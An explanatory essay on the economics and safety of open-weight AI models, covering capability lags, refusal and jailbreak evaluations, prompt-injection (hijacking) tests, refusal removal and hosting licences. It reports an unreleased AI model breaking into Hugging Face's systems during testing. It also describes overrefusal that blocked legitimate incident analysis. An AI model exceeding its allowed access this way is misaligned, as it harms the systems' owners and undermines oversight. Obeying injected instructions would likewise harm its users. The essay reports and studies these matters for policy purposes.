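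So far, OpenAI's requirements for its strongest models seem to have become stricter. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its safety framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing and its upcoming Astra model had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had also begun requiring a new kind of monitoring when training its most capable models, which added about 20% to the computing required. On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework in *Path to Astra* and classed Astra as its first Critical model, which meant stronger safeguards. A company can take most of these measures only while it keeps the weights, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would build into an open model.

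The US government briefly wrote a similar comparison into law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. Officials reasoned that a hostile government wouldn't bother to steal a model when it could download a better one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, had used only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the 10²⁶ threshold still determined which closed models needed a licence.

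In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Had it lasted, each more powerful open release could have exempted more closed models, and no later event would have brought them back under control. A developer in China could in principle have loosened American export controls by publishing a model. Exempting these models makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a freely available one. The same approach would be a poor way to set safeguards, because the least careful developer would decide how careful everyone else has to be.

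### When there is no substitute yet

The marginal-risk argument is weakest for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous new level of capability, because a misuser whose request is refused can't yet download an equally good substitute. Later developers may be right that their safeguards would avert little harm, but the first developer can't make that argument, because its own decision determines whether P(k) falls. Developers face this decision again at each new level, even if unsafeguarded models were released at the previous one.

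Closed models usually reach a given level of capability before open models do. Their service-level safeguards, though imperfect, protect third parties until an open model catches up. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

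Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag separately for each major open model. He found the first public closed model that scored at least as well on a common index and counted the days between the two releases. Several flagship open models were two to six months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, only 64 days after the release of the closed model it matched. By 3 December no open model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows between strong open releases and shrinks when the next one appears, which is one reason estimates made in different months disagree.

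Open models are somewhat further behind in cyberattacks, the area where the comparison matters most for misuse. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, although AISI considers that comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Because the tests differ, this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

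Individual skills can spread faster or more slowly than these averages suggest. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a benchmark of attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of them. Closed models first solved at least one in early 2026, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that July, has also solved at least one. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

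The same testers also found a skill that still had no open substitute. They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A single figure for how far open models lag can therefore hide a larger gap in the skill that a particular attacker needs.

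All these estimates start from the day a closed model became public. Labs may have reached the same level earlier with private models, but outside defenders generally can't use those, so the public release is the more useful starting point.

### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools without safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" for much the same reason.

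An invented example shows the value of a lag between closed and open models. Suppose misuse of a new capability would do 10 units of damage a month until defenders adapt, and that they need 12 months from the day a closed model first has the capability. If an unsafeguarded open model with the same capability came out that day, the total damage would be 120 units. With a four-month lag it would be 80, and with a seven-month lag 50, provided that the closed model's safeguards hold and defenders use the time.

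Defenders may not use the extra time, or may need much longer than a year. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but hospitals and water utilities often run old systems that are hard to update. Defences against a new biological threat, such as vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, can take years to build. A four-month delay therefore helps more against some attacks than others.

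The leading open-weight developer can lengthen this period by delaying its release, but only until another open-weight developer reaches the same level. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon were the next to reach that level, Moonshot could have given defenders roughly three more months by waiting, which would avert another 30 of damage in the example. Another Chinese developer might well have reached it sooner. A mid-ranked developer would give defenders no extra time by waiting, since its model's capabilities are already available elsewhere.

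Built-in safeguards can also delay the spread of a model's dangerous abilities after release, until someone removes the safeguards and shares the result. If a competent team can strip out the model's refusals in a day, the refusals add about a day of delay. Filtering the training data could add more because it takes longer to reverse.

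## What successive open-weight releases show

If competition is pushing safeguards down, a developer's new models should refuse fewer harmful requests than its old ones did on the same test, or the developer should be dropping precautions it used to take. If safeguards are ratcheting up, refusals and testing should improve from one release to the next, with few reversals. Safeguards could also stay weak, like environmental standards in the countries Porter described as stuck at the bottom.

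The best, the typical and the least safeguarded releases can move in different directions. The best safeguarded release shows how much protection a developer can add and still compete. The least safeguarded release at a given level of capability sets a minimum that later releases can't raise, although models at each new level can be better protected. If the strongest open model helps with attacks as readily as its weaker predecessor did, people who misuse it are better off, even though the refusal rate is the same.

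### GLM-5.2 under test

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. Testers for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) downloaded the weights, ran them on their own servers and measured several safeguards separately.

In one test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading a company's defences. The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around refusals, and kept the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

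But the model never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that an attacker might do, without calling them attacks. The tasks came from the Chrome benchmark later used to test Kimi K3, and each gave the model up to 300 turns to build a program that exploited a known flaw. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

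Z.ai may not regard this as a fault, since security engineers build the same exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The testers scored only whether a model answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much a would-be attacker would learn.

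GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking. The testers set it to work in a simulated office and hid an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each situation they used the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. They also ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This search covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the instructions.

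These results partly fit the distinction between safeguards that protect customers and those that protect third parties. GLM-5.2 was strongest at resisting hijacking, which customers want, and weakest at refusing to build exploits, which would mainly protect third parties. But it also refused most of the openly malicious requests, and few customers would pay extra for that. Z.ai may have added these refusals to protect its reputation, or because they were easy to add.

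CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. The American models were closed, and CAISI ran them with their service-level safeguards switched on, including separate filters for dangerous subjects. It ran the Chinese models from their weights alone, as anyone hosting them privately would. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a model to misuse, but the gap in results doesn't show that American developers build stronger safeguards into the weights themselves.

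The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2's result may be worse than on the 30 malicious requests because the tests differed in how openly they stated a harmful purpose. Quoting only one of these tests could make the model look either safe or unsafe.

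### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. The most secure, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

GLM-5.2 looks far better than that, but the tests were not identical, and a different company made the model. The comparison within the 2026 assessment is more reliable because CAISI ran the same tests on newer models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant than those models to both jailbreaks and hijacking. Protection in the best Chinese open-weight model had therefore probably improved since 2025, while competitors were still releasing models with weaker protection.

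Between those two reports, in November 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It published results on the model's abilities, popularity and political censorship, but none on refusals of dangerous requests. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in the censorship test, compared with 7% in English. Developers can evidently build restrictions into weights, and they may do so more thoroughly where a government insists on it.

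Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 had attempted to build exploits just as readily, but Kimi K3 was better at it. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark of Chrome flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step network attack, against 11.

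Within about a month, the leading open-weight model became more capable at exploit development and still refused no such requests. This is the closest thing to a public measurement of the safety floor at a new level of capability, and it shows no improvement. However, it covers only one kind of request, and the testers called their assessment preliminary. They did not report how Kimi K3 handled openly malicious requests or requests about biology.

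### Four generations of Gemma

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one model from each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma family. A program started with 400 harmful requests, disguised and reworded them in many ways, and kept the versions that worked best against each model. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the share of the resulting attacks that succeeded.

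| | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All attacks** | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| **Cybercrime** | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| **Chemical and biological** | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0% |
| **Misinformation** | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma's safeguards weakened in the third generation and then recovered to their best level so far, which fits neither a strict upward ratchet nor a race to the bottom. The recovery was uneven. Gemma 4 resisted nearly all the cybercrime attacks but remained easy to prompt into writing misinformation.

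The slip may have had little to do with competition, since a developer's models can become less safe without any decision to lower standards. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images as well as text, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disturbed the earlier safety training. A change in Google's training data or methods could also explain the slip.

The numbers are rough. Mitra ran the attack program three times on each model, too few for any difference between two generations to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Still, all three runs on Gemma 3 produced more harmful answers than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and the same pattern appeared when Mitra sent the 400 requests without disguising them. A second, larger judge reviewed 46 of the answers the first had called harmful and confirmed only 34. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters,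 so the effect of a newer generation is mixed up with the effect of a larger model.

### Newer models from many developers

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models each control a simulated robot in a hospital room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine, and counted how often its response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones.

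In an analysis of 45 open-weight models, newer and larger models broke the rules less often. A model one standard deviation newer than average did so about 13 percentage points less often than an average model of the same size. Being one standard deviation larger was associated with a drop of about 10 points. After accounting for age and size, the researchers found almost no difference between model families, but they compared only four.

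This is some of the better evidence that the typical open-weight release is improving, since the models came out over more than two years and all faced the same test. But even the improved models often obeyed. The 14 medical versions of general models in the sample were on the whole no safer than the originals, so a hospital can't assume that adapting an open model to medicine makes it more careful. Reminding the 17 worst models to be responsible reduced their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

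Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found less encouraging evidence in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They tested 21 open-weight models on hate speech and other sensitive material, and each family behaved roughly the same way from one generation to the next. Llama models produced very little harmful content but refused many harmless requests. Qwen models refused few harmless requests throughout, and their rate of harmful answers fell slightly. The study covers mostly older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and only a few generations of each family, so it can't rule out larger changes in newer models.

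Llama ranked very differently in the two studies. It was the worst family in the hospital test, with an average violation rate of 80.7%, but among the safest in the hate-speech tests. Meta's training may have covered offensive writing much better than harmful commands to a robot. A typical safeguard level is therefore hard to state as a single number, and a family whose safeguards look stable on one subject could be getting stronger or weaker on another.

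### What refusals cost ordinary users

In the two-developer game, a developer that adds safeguards when the other doesn't loses revenue, partly because refusals annoy users. Both studies tested whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Across the 21 models in the hate-speech tests, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no connection. On one set of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B did slightly worse on the toxic requests and refused 11% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refused a harmless request, but gave harmful answers to nearly 30% of the toxic ones.

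Nakao and Takemoto likewise found no significant connection across their 72 models. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions that broke the rules least were more likely to refuse harmless instructions. Those are closed models, and there were only seven in each family. Still, the result suggests that a developer may face a trade-off when it adjusts its own model, even though some rivals do better on both counts.

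A developer that can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones therefore loses fewer customers by refusing, which weakens one of the forces behind a race to the bottom. This skill doesn't help with exploit development, where a legitimate request and a criminal one may have identical wording.

### Safer code

If a model writes a program with a security hole, the customer who uses the program is usually among the victims. Competition should therefore reward developers more for fixing this than for making the model refuse to help an attacker.

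*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model families, five of them open-weight, through three successive releases. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs for each of the same 119 programming tasks, with instructions that did not mention security. The researchers ran every program once to check that it worked and once to see whether it withstood an attack, then measured the gap between how many worked and how many were also secure.

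All five open-weight families narrowed the gap significantly, but none closed it. With more families in the sample, the difference an earlier study found between open and closed families disappeared. That study had found improvement in two closed families but none in Llama, its only open one, which suggested that openness was a disadvantage. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro still had a gap as wide as the one the earlier study found for Llama. Some of the newest models also reintroduced types of weakness that their predecessors lacked.

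This rise is clearer than any in the refusal studies, and it comes where buyers benefit most. But it could result from better general programming skill, since a model that understands code better will probably write safer code even if its developer never tried to improve security.

### Why the trend is hard to explain

The refusal results have the same problem. Larger models may refuse more reliably because they understand requests better. Developers may also have copied one another's training methods, responded to customers or prepared for regulation. None of these studies measured competitive pressure, so none can show whether competition strengthened safeguards or slowed their improvement.

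A better test would resemble Konisky's study of American states. It would check whether a developer weakens the safeguards on its next model after a competitor releases a less restrictive one, and whether it strengthens them after a competitor becomes stricter. This would require running the same safeguard test on many releases, with enough time between them for developers to react. CAISI's reports could eventually supply these results if CAISI kept its tests constant.

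### What developers disclose

Outsiders can test a model, but they can see which precautions were taken during training only if the developer describes them. Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face among those that released a language model in 2025. They read the documentation for each organisation's most popular 2025 model and noted which precautions it mentioned.

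| Precaution | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing tampered copies | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Making copies traceable | 0 of 10 |

Most descriptions of data selection were short. Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote roughly a paragraph each, and IBM wrote a separate section. Some of these passages covered later training rather than the filtering of pretraining data, which is more durable. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five precautions.

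Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may take a precaution without reporting it. Their table also leaves out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had published, because users can switch them off. The table therefore measures what developers report about their safeguards more than the safeguards they use.

That openness matters for competition because developers can hold each other to their safeguards only if they notice when a rival drops one. A developer can test a rival's refusals in an afternoon, but it can't easily tell whether the rival filtered its training data or how hard it tried to break the model before release. If nobody reports these precautions, a company can drop them without giving competitors a reason to respond.

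The survey describes models from 2025. The best practice has since advanced, with the tampering test for Inkling and the staged release of GLM-5.3.

### Testing before recent releases

OpenAI set the example for testing with gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. The copies were still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open-weight models.

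OpenAI did not repeat the exercise for gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair of open models that sort content according to a policy the user supplies. It reasoned in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that the earlier worst-case results still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. It did test how the models behaved as chatbots, since someone could use them that way. Relying on earlier results seems reasonable for a minor variation on an existing model, but it would be a poor habit for larger ones.

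When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that because the model was better at science, it had tested whether the model could help people make harmful substances and found the risk to be low. The decline in safety that Mitra later measured in Gemma 3 was mostly in cybercrime and misinformation. A developer can test for the danger it considers most serious and still release a model that is easier to misuse in other ways.

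Meta's disclosure has improved from a low starting point. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticised the company for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Meta did publish one for a later model that writes and analyses code. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the company tested for catastrophic risks and for undesirable tendencies in the model's behaviour before releasing the weights. It also acknowledged that a fuller test of hacking ability would include malicious retraining. The comparison is imperfect because a specialised coding model is easier to assess than a flagship model.

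Meta justified the release by arguing that the model added no serious risk beyond that of existing AI systems. Thinking Machines made much the same argument for Inkling. If existing systems become riskier, this baseline rises, so the standard for passing can loosen even as testing becomes more thorough.

Reflection AI, an American start-up, published the weights of its first large language model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data and had testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The company rated the model's risk as "Limited" under its own framework. Beam scored 64.6% on a test of refusing dangerous biology requests, the second-best of 13 models. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that a new entrant can add safeguards that many established developers had not reported and still release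 a competitive model.

### After someone changes the weights

Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection also published software for customising Beam and tools that measure how a customisation affects the safety guardrails. A business can use these tools to check whether it has accidentally weakened the refusals, but someone who wants to misuse Beam could also use them to confirm that the refusals were gone.

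Nearly all the outside tests described above used models as their developers had published them. CAISI says its results give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts and did not test copies with the refusals removed. A high refusal rate mostly shows how the model will respond to people who download it and leave it unchanged.

There is little sign that refusals in newer models are consistently harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), named after a common way of removing refusals from a model's weights, compared recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and found no uniform increase in difficulty. Gemma 4's strong results against disguised requests are therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist weight editing.

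## Buyers, hosting companies and reputation

Some safeguards may pay for themselves. In the two-developer example, a developer kept its safeguards if they attracted customers, or if leaving them out would lose it more than 15 in business. The likelihood of either depends on why the developer gives its model away and on what its customers want and can check.

### Why firms publish weights

Zixuan Li, who manages products and strategy at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said in a ChinaTalk interview that the company wanted to contribute to research but also had trouble selling to Americans. Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* reproduces his remarks. Most AI companies sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Li said that when the company is Chinese, American customers "just don't accept your API" because they want their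 data to stay in the United States, but they will use the same model on their own chips or through an American host.

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and showed that a company could become famous by giving away a model and still earn money from its own service. Moonshot's first Kimi model was also closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Moonshot is also short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups when Kimi K3 came out, so it needs other companies to run its models. Publicity helps with investors too. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and is preparing for a possible stock market listing, Outlook Business reported.

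Firms with large clouds of their own have less to gain from publishing their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model for its own service, probably for business reasons, as Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* It published its top model again with Qwen 3.8. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba between technical staff who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. It is still uncertain whether giving models away is sustainable as a long-term business, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

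A company that publishes weights for publicity has reason to fear a scandal, but it also has reason to avoid refusals, because it wants as many people as possible to try the model and like it. When the distrust that Li described leads an American customer to run Z.ai's model through an American host, Z.ai can no longer monitor requests or close accounts, and only the host can.

### What buyers ask for

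Buyers will probably be willing to pay for safeguards that protect themselves, such as resistance to hijacking, but not for those that protect third parties. The available evidence on business customers mostly fits this prediction. The consultant Pareekh Jain, quoted in an article on longform.social, expects Western companies considering GLM-5.2 to want independent benchmark results, successful use by other large companies, security and governance controls, and a promise of long-term support. Forkast describes data security concerns as a hurdle to large-scale use of Chinese models by American companies. These concerns all relate to the buyer's own risk, although "governance controls" might include a filter that also protects others.

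Companies are adopting open-weight models for lower costs, privacy and control, but many aren't dealing with the risks, even those to themselves, according to *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026).

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted the safety-related terms in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the differences in these counts, and who made the model explained much more. If users were choosing models for their safeguards, the popular models would probably describe those safeguards at greater length. This is only a rough test, because a model with weak safeguards can have a long safety section, and a hobbyist's download counts as much as a bank's.

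Developers sometimes lose customers when their models refuse requests. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Krell, a security specialist, told SC Media that newer Claude models increasingly block legitimate analysis, so Krell has stayed on an older one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited the Hugging Face case to argue that such limits only make American models less competitive.

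The evidence doesn't fully support Sacks's conclusion. Hugging Face said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and running GLM-5.2 itself had the separate advantage of keeping stolen credentials in-house. In the same post, Sacks complained that the leading closed labs were already a duopoly in revenue from AI models. Their models refuse more than most open ones, so refusals evidently don't deter most paying customers. Customers may tolerate the refusals because the models are more capable, in which case they would tolerate fewer from a less capable open model.

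There is also demand for models without refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 modified versions of open-weight models and tested 20 of them. Those 20 complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. More than half of the modified versions came in a format suited to home computers. People download them for many reasons, including fiction, role-play and security work, so the study doesn't establish how many users mean harm. A developer who adds refusals therefore loses some users to a modified copy of its own model rather than to a rival. Those users still count towards the model's popularity, which weakens the competitive reason for leaving refusals out.

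Overall, buyers seem indifferent to safeguards that protect third parties until those safeguards interfere with their work. In the two-developer game, a developer that adds safeguards when its rival does not therefore loses little revenue on a general chatbot but considerable revenue on a model aimed at security engineers.

### When buyers can't see the quality

Even a safeguard that buyers want may go unrewarded if they can't tell whether a model has it. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Suppose cars are worth anywhere from $0 to $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and half as much again to a buyer. Every car should change hands. But buyers can't distinguish good cars from bad ones, so all cars sell at one price, p, and only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer is worth p/2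 to its owner and therefore

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer. Buyers won't pay p for something worth three quarters of p, whatever p is, and the market collapses.

Careful developers don't withdraw in this way when their models are free, because there is no price that can fall. But they earn nothing extra for precautions that users can't see, such as data filtering or testing before release, so these are the obvious ones to skip when money or time is short.

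Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies. Developers of free models rarely offer guarantees. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, for example, provides the model "as is" and disclaims all liability.

Brand names can do more. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) argued that a company will keep a promise about quality, even one that no court would enforce, if it earns enough from returning customers to lose more by cheating than it saves. Carl Shapiro (1983) worked out the lowest price at which this is true:

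p = c + r(c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of good quality, c₀ is the cost of the lowest quality the company could get away with, and r is the interest rate over the time customers need to notice the difference. Suppose a hosting company spends $1.00 to process a million tokens with a good filter and $0.90 without one, and interest is 10% a year. If customers notice a missing filter within a year, the company will keep the filter if it can charge at least $1.01. If they take ten years to notice, it must be able to charge at least $1.16, and if they never notice, no price is high enough.

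A free download earns nothing, so any profit a developer stands to lose must come from hosting, investors or another product. Z.ai and Moonshot both have some at stake. Customers would soon notice if agents running on GLM-5.2 kept obeying strangers' emails, so reputation can give developers a reason to make models resist hijacking. It gives them much less reason to protect against biological misuse, because users don't discover missing safeguards by using the model and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

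Outside testing shortens the time it takes to notice weak safeguards. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, which found mixed results on safeguards, 22 days after the model's release. But reputation does not restrain the people who remove refusals from models, and it may even lead them to work more carefully. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of the downloads of modified versions, which suggests that users return to those who do it well.

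Certification suits open-weight models better than most products because one test can cover millions of identical copies, whereas each used car needs its own inspection. A developer can publish a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, which anyone can use to check that a copy matches the version the certifier tested. The certificate no longer applies once someone changes the weights. Someone also has to pay for the test even though nobody pays for the model, and if the developer pays, the certifier has a reason to be lenient. Certificates would help a bank choose a supplier, but someone planning to misuse a model would ignore them or use poor results to find a less safe one.

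A minimum quality standard removes the worst products from the market. Hayne Leland (1979) showed that this can benefit buyers who can't judge quality, especially if they value it highly and it is cheap to provide. He also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard will probably make it too strict, because a strict standard keeps out competitors.

Uri Ronnen (1991) found a further benefit of minimum standards in a market of two firms whose quality buyers can see. The standard forces the worse firm to improve. The better firm then improves too, to stay distinct, but by less. The products become more alike, so the firms compete harder on price, and buyers gain from both the better quality and the stronger price competition. But developers of free models don't compete on price, and they have no reason to stay ahead on a safeguard that buyers don't value. A minimum standard for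 protecting third parties would therefore probably bring weaker developers up to the minimum without leading the others to improve.

Still, only a minimum standard, of these remedies, can work when buyers don't care about the quality it covers. It requires someone who can keep a substandard model off the market. A government can try to do this by law, and a hosting company can do it by refusing to host the model.

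### What hosts and repositories require

Hosting companies have the most influence over the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it on their own equipment. For a small model that fits on a laptop, the only useful point of control is the site that distributes the file.

Hosting sites sometimes raise their standards under commercial pressure. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after payment companies, which didn't want to be associated with them, pressed it to change its rules. The ban removed the models from the most convenient place to find them, but 404 Media reported that July that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The least strict site therefore limits what the others can achieve.

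Companies that rent out access to models could filter every request, but they mostly leave the decision to the customer. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, it turned on a content filter by default but let customers opt out. NVIDIA tells customers on its GLM-5.2 page that deploying the model safely requires further testing for their own use. The first two prohibitions in Databricks's terms for Moonshot's Kimi models protect Moonshot's business by forbidding customers to build competing AI with the models or remove Moonshot's notices.

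Default filters are still useful because many customers never change them. But a host that requires strict filtering may lose customers to one that doesn't, so hosts face much the same dilemma as developers.

Until recently, developers had little say in how people used their open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the most popular models came with permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use the model for any purpose. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Such a policy may not bind anyone if the licence has already granted unconditional rights, and the developer usually can't see what users are doing.

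In the summer of 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai began requiring large hosting companies to contact them before hosting some of their models. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports the terms for Alibaba's largest model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* reports Z.ai's terms. Users of Qwen's Flash-Next model have posted its licence on Hugging Face.

| Model | Who has to ask | What they need |
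|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K3** | Hosts with revenue above $20 million a year | A separate agreement with Moonshot |
| **Qwen3.8-Max** | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants with revenue above $50 million a year | A separate licence from Alibaba |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next** | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants of any size | A separate licence from Alibaba |
| **GLM-5.3** | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion a year | A security review by Z.ai |

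The revenue figures include affiliated companies. Moonshot and Alibaba want a share of what hosts earn from their models. But their agreements with hosts also let a developer keep some control over the companies that run its model for others, which it normally loses by publishing the weights. Moonshot could restore some service-level safeguards after release by requiring its partners to filter requests, keep records and cut off abusive customers, and by ending the agreement with any that refused.

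The economics could support this. Willison (2026) found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at the same price. If hosts aren't undercutting one another, they probably earn a margin on the model, which they could lose by breaking the developer's rules. Klein and Leffler's argument then applies to hosts, with Moonshot instead of the customer watching for violations.

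Nothing suggests that Moonshot is using its leverage in this way. Its published licence requires only that users obey the law, although its private agreements may require more. A developer that takes a share of revenue also has a financial reason to overlook a partner's lax filtering. Of the four licences, only Z.ai's has a security condition. However, Z.ai decides what the review covers, and the $10 billion threshold exempts all but the largest technology companies, so it leaves out the small hosts that a misuser looking for a careless one would try.

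None of these licences restrains someone who runs the model privately and ignores the terms. A licence may be hard to enforce even against a host, because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, as Chae and colleagues point out. Alibaba also can't restrict hosts of its smaller Qwen3.8-27B in this way, because it published that model under the permissive Apache licence.

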